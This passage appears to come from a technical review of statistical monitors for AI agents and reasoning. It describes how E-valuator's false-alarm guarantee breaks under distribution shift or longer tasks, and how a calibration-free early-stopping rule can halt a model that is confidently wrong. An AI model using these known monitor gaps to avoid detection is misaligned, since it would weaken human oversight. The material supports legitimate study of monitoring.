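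The guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. If a new executor explains its steps less clearly and the judge scores its successful runs lower, the false alarm rate can rise far above α, and the method won't detect this. Longer tasks can have the same effect. For steps beyond those in the calibration data, E-valuator reuses the regression it learned for the last step, and every extra step is another chance to cross the threshold. After changing the task or executor, the developer has to collect and label new runs before the guarantee applies again.

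*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) argues that stopping rules tuned on held-out data are unlikely to transfer, and proposes one that needs no calibration set. The rule tests whether a signal from the model's reasoning, such as its confidence, is drifting in one direction. It guarantees a limit on how often the system stops without such drift, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, so it could stop a model that has grown steadily more confident in a wrong answer.
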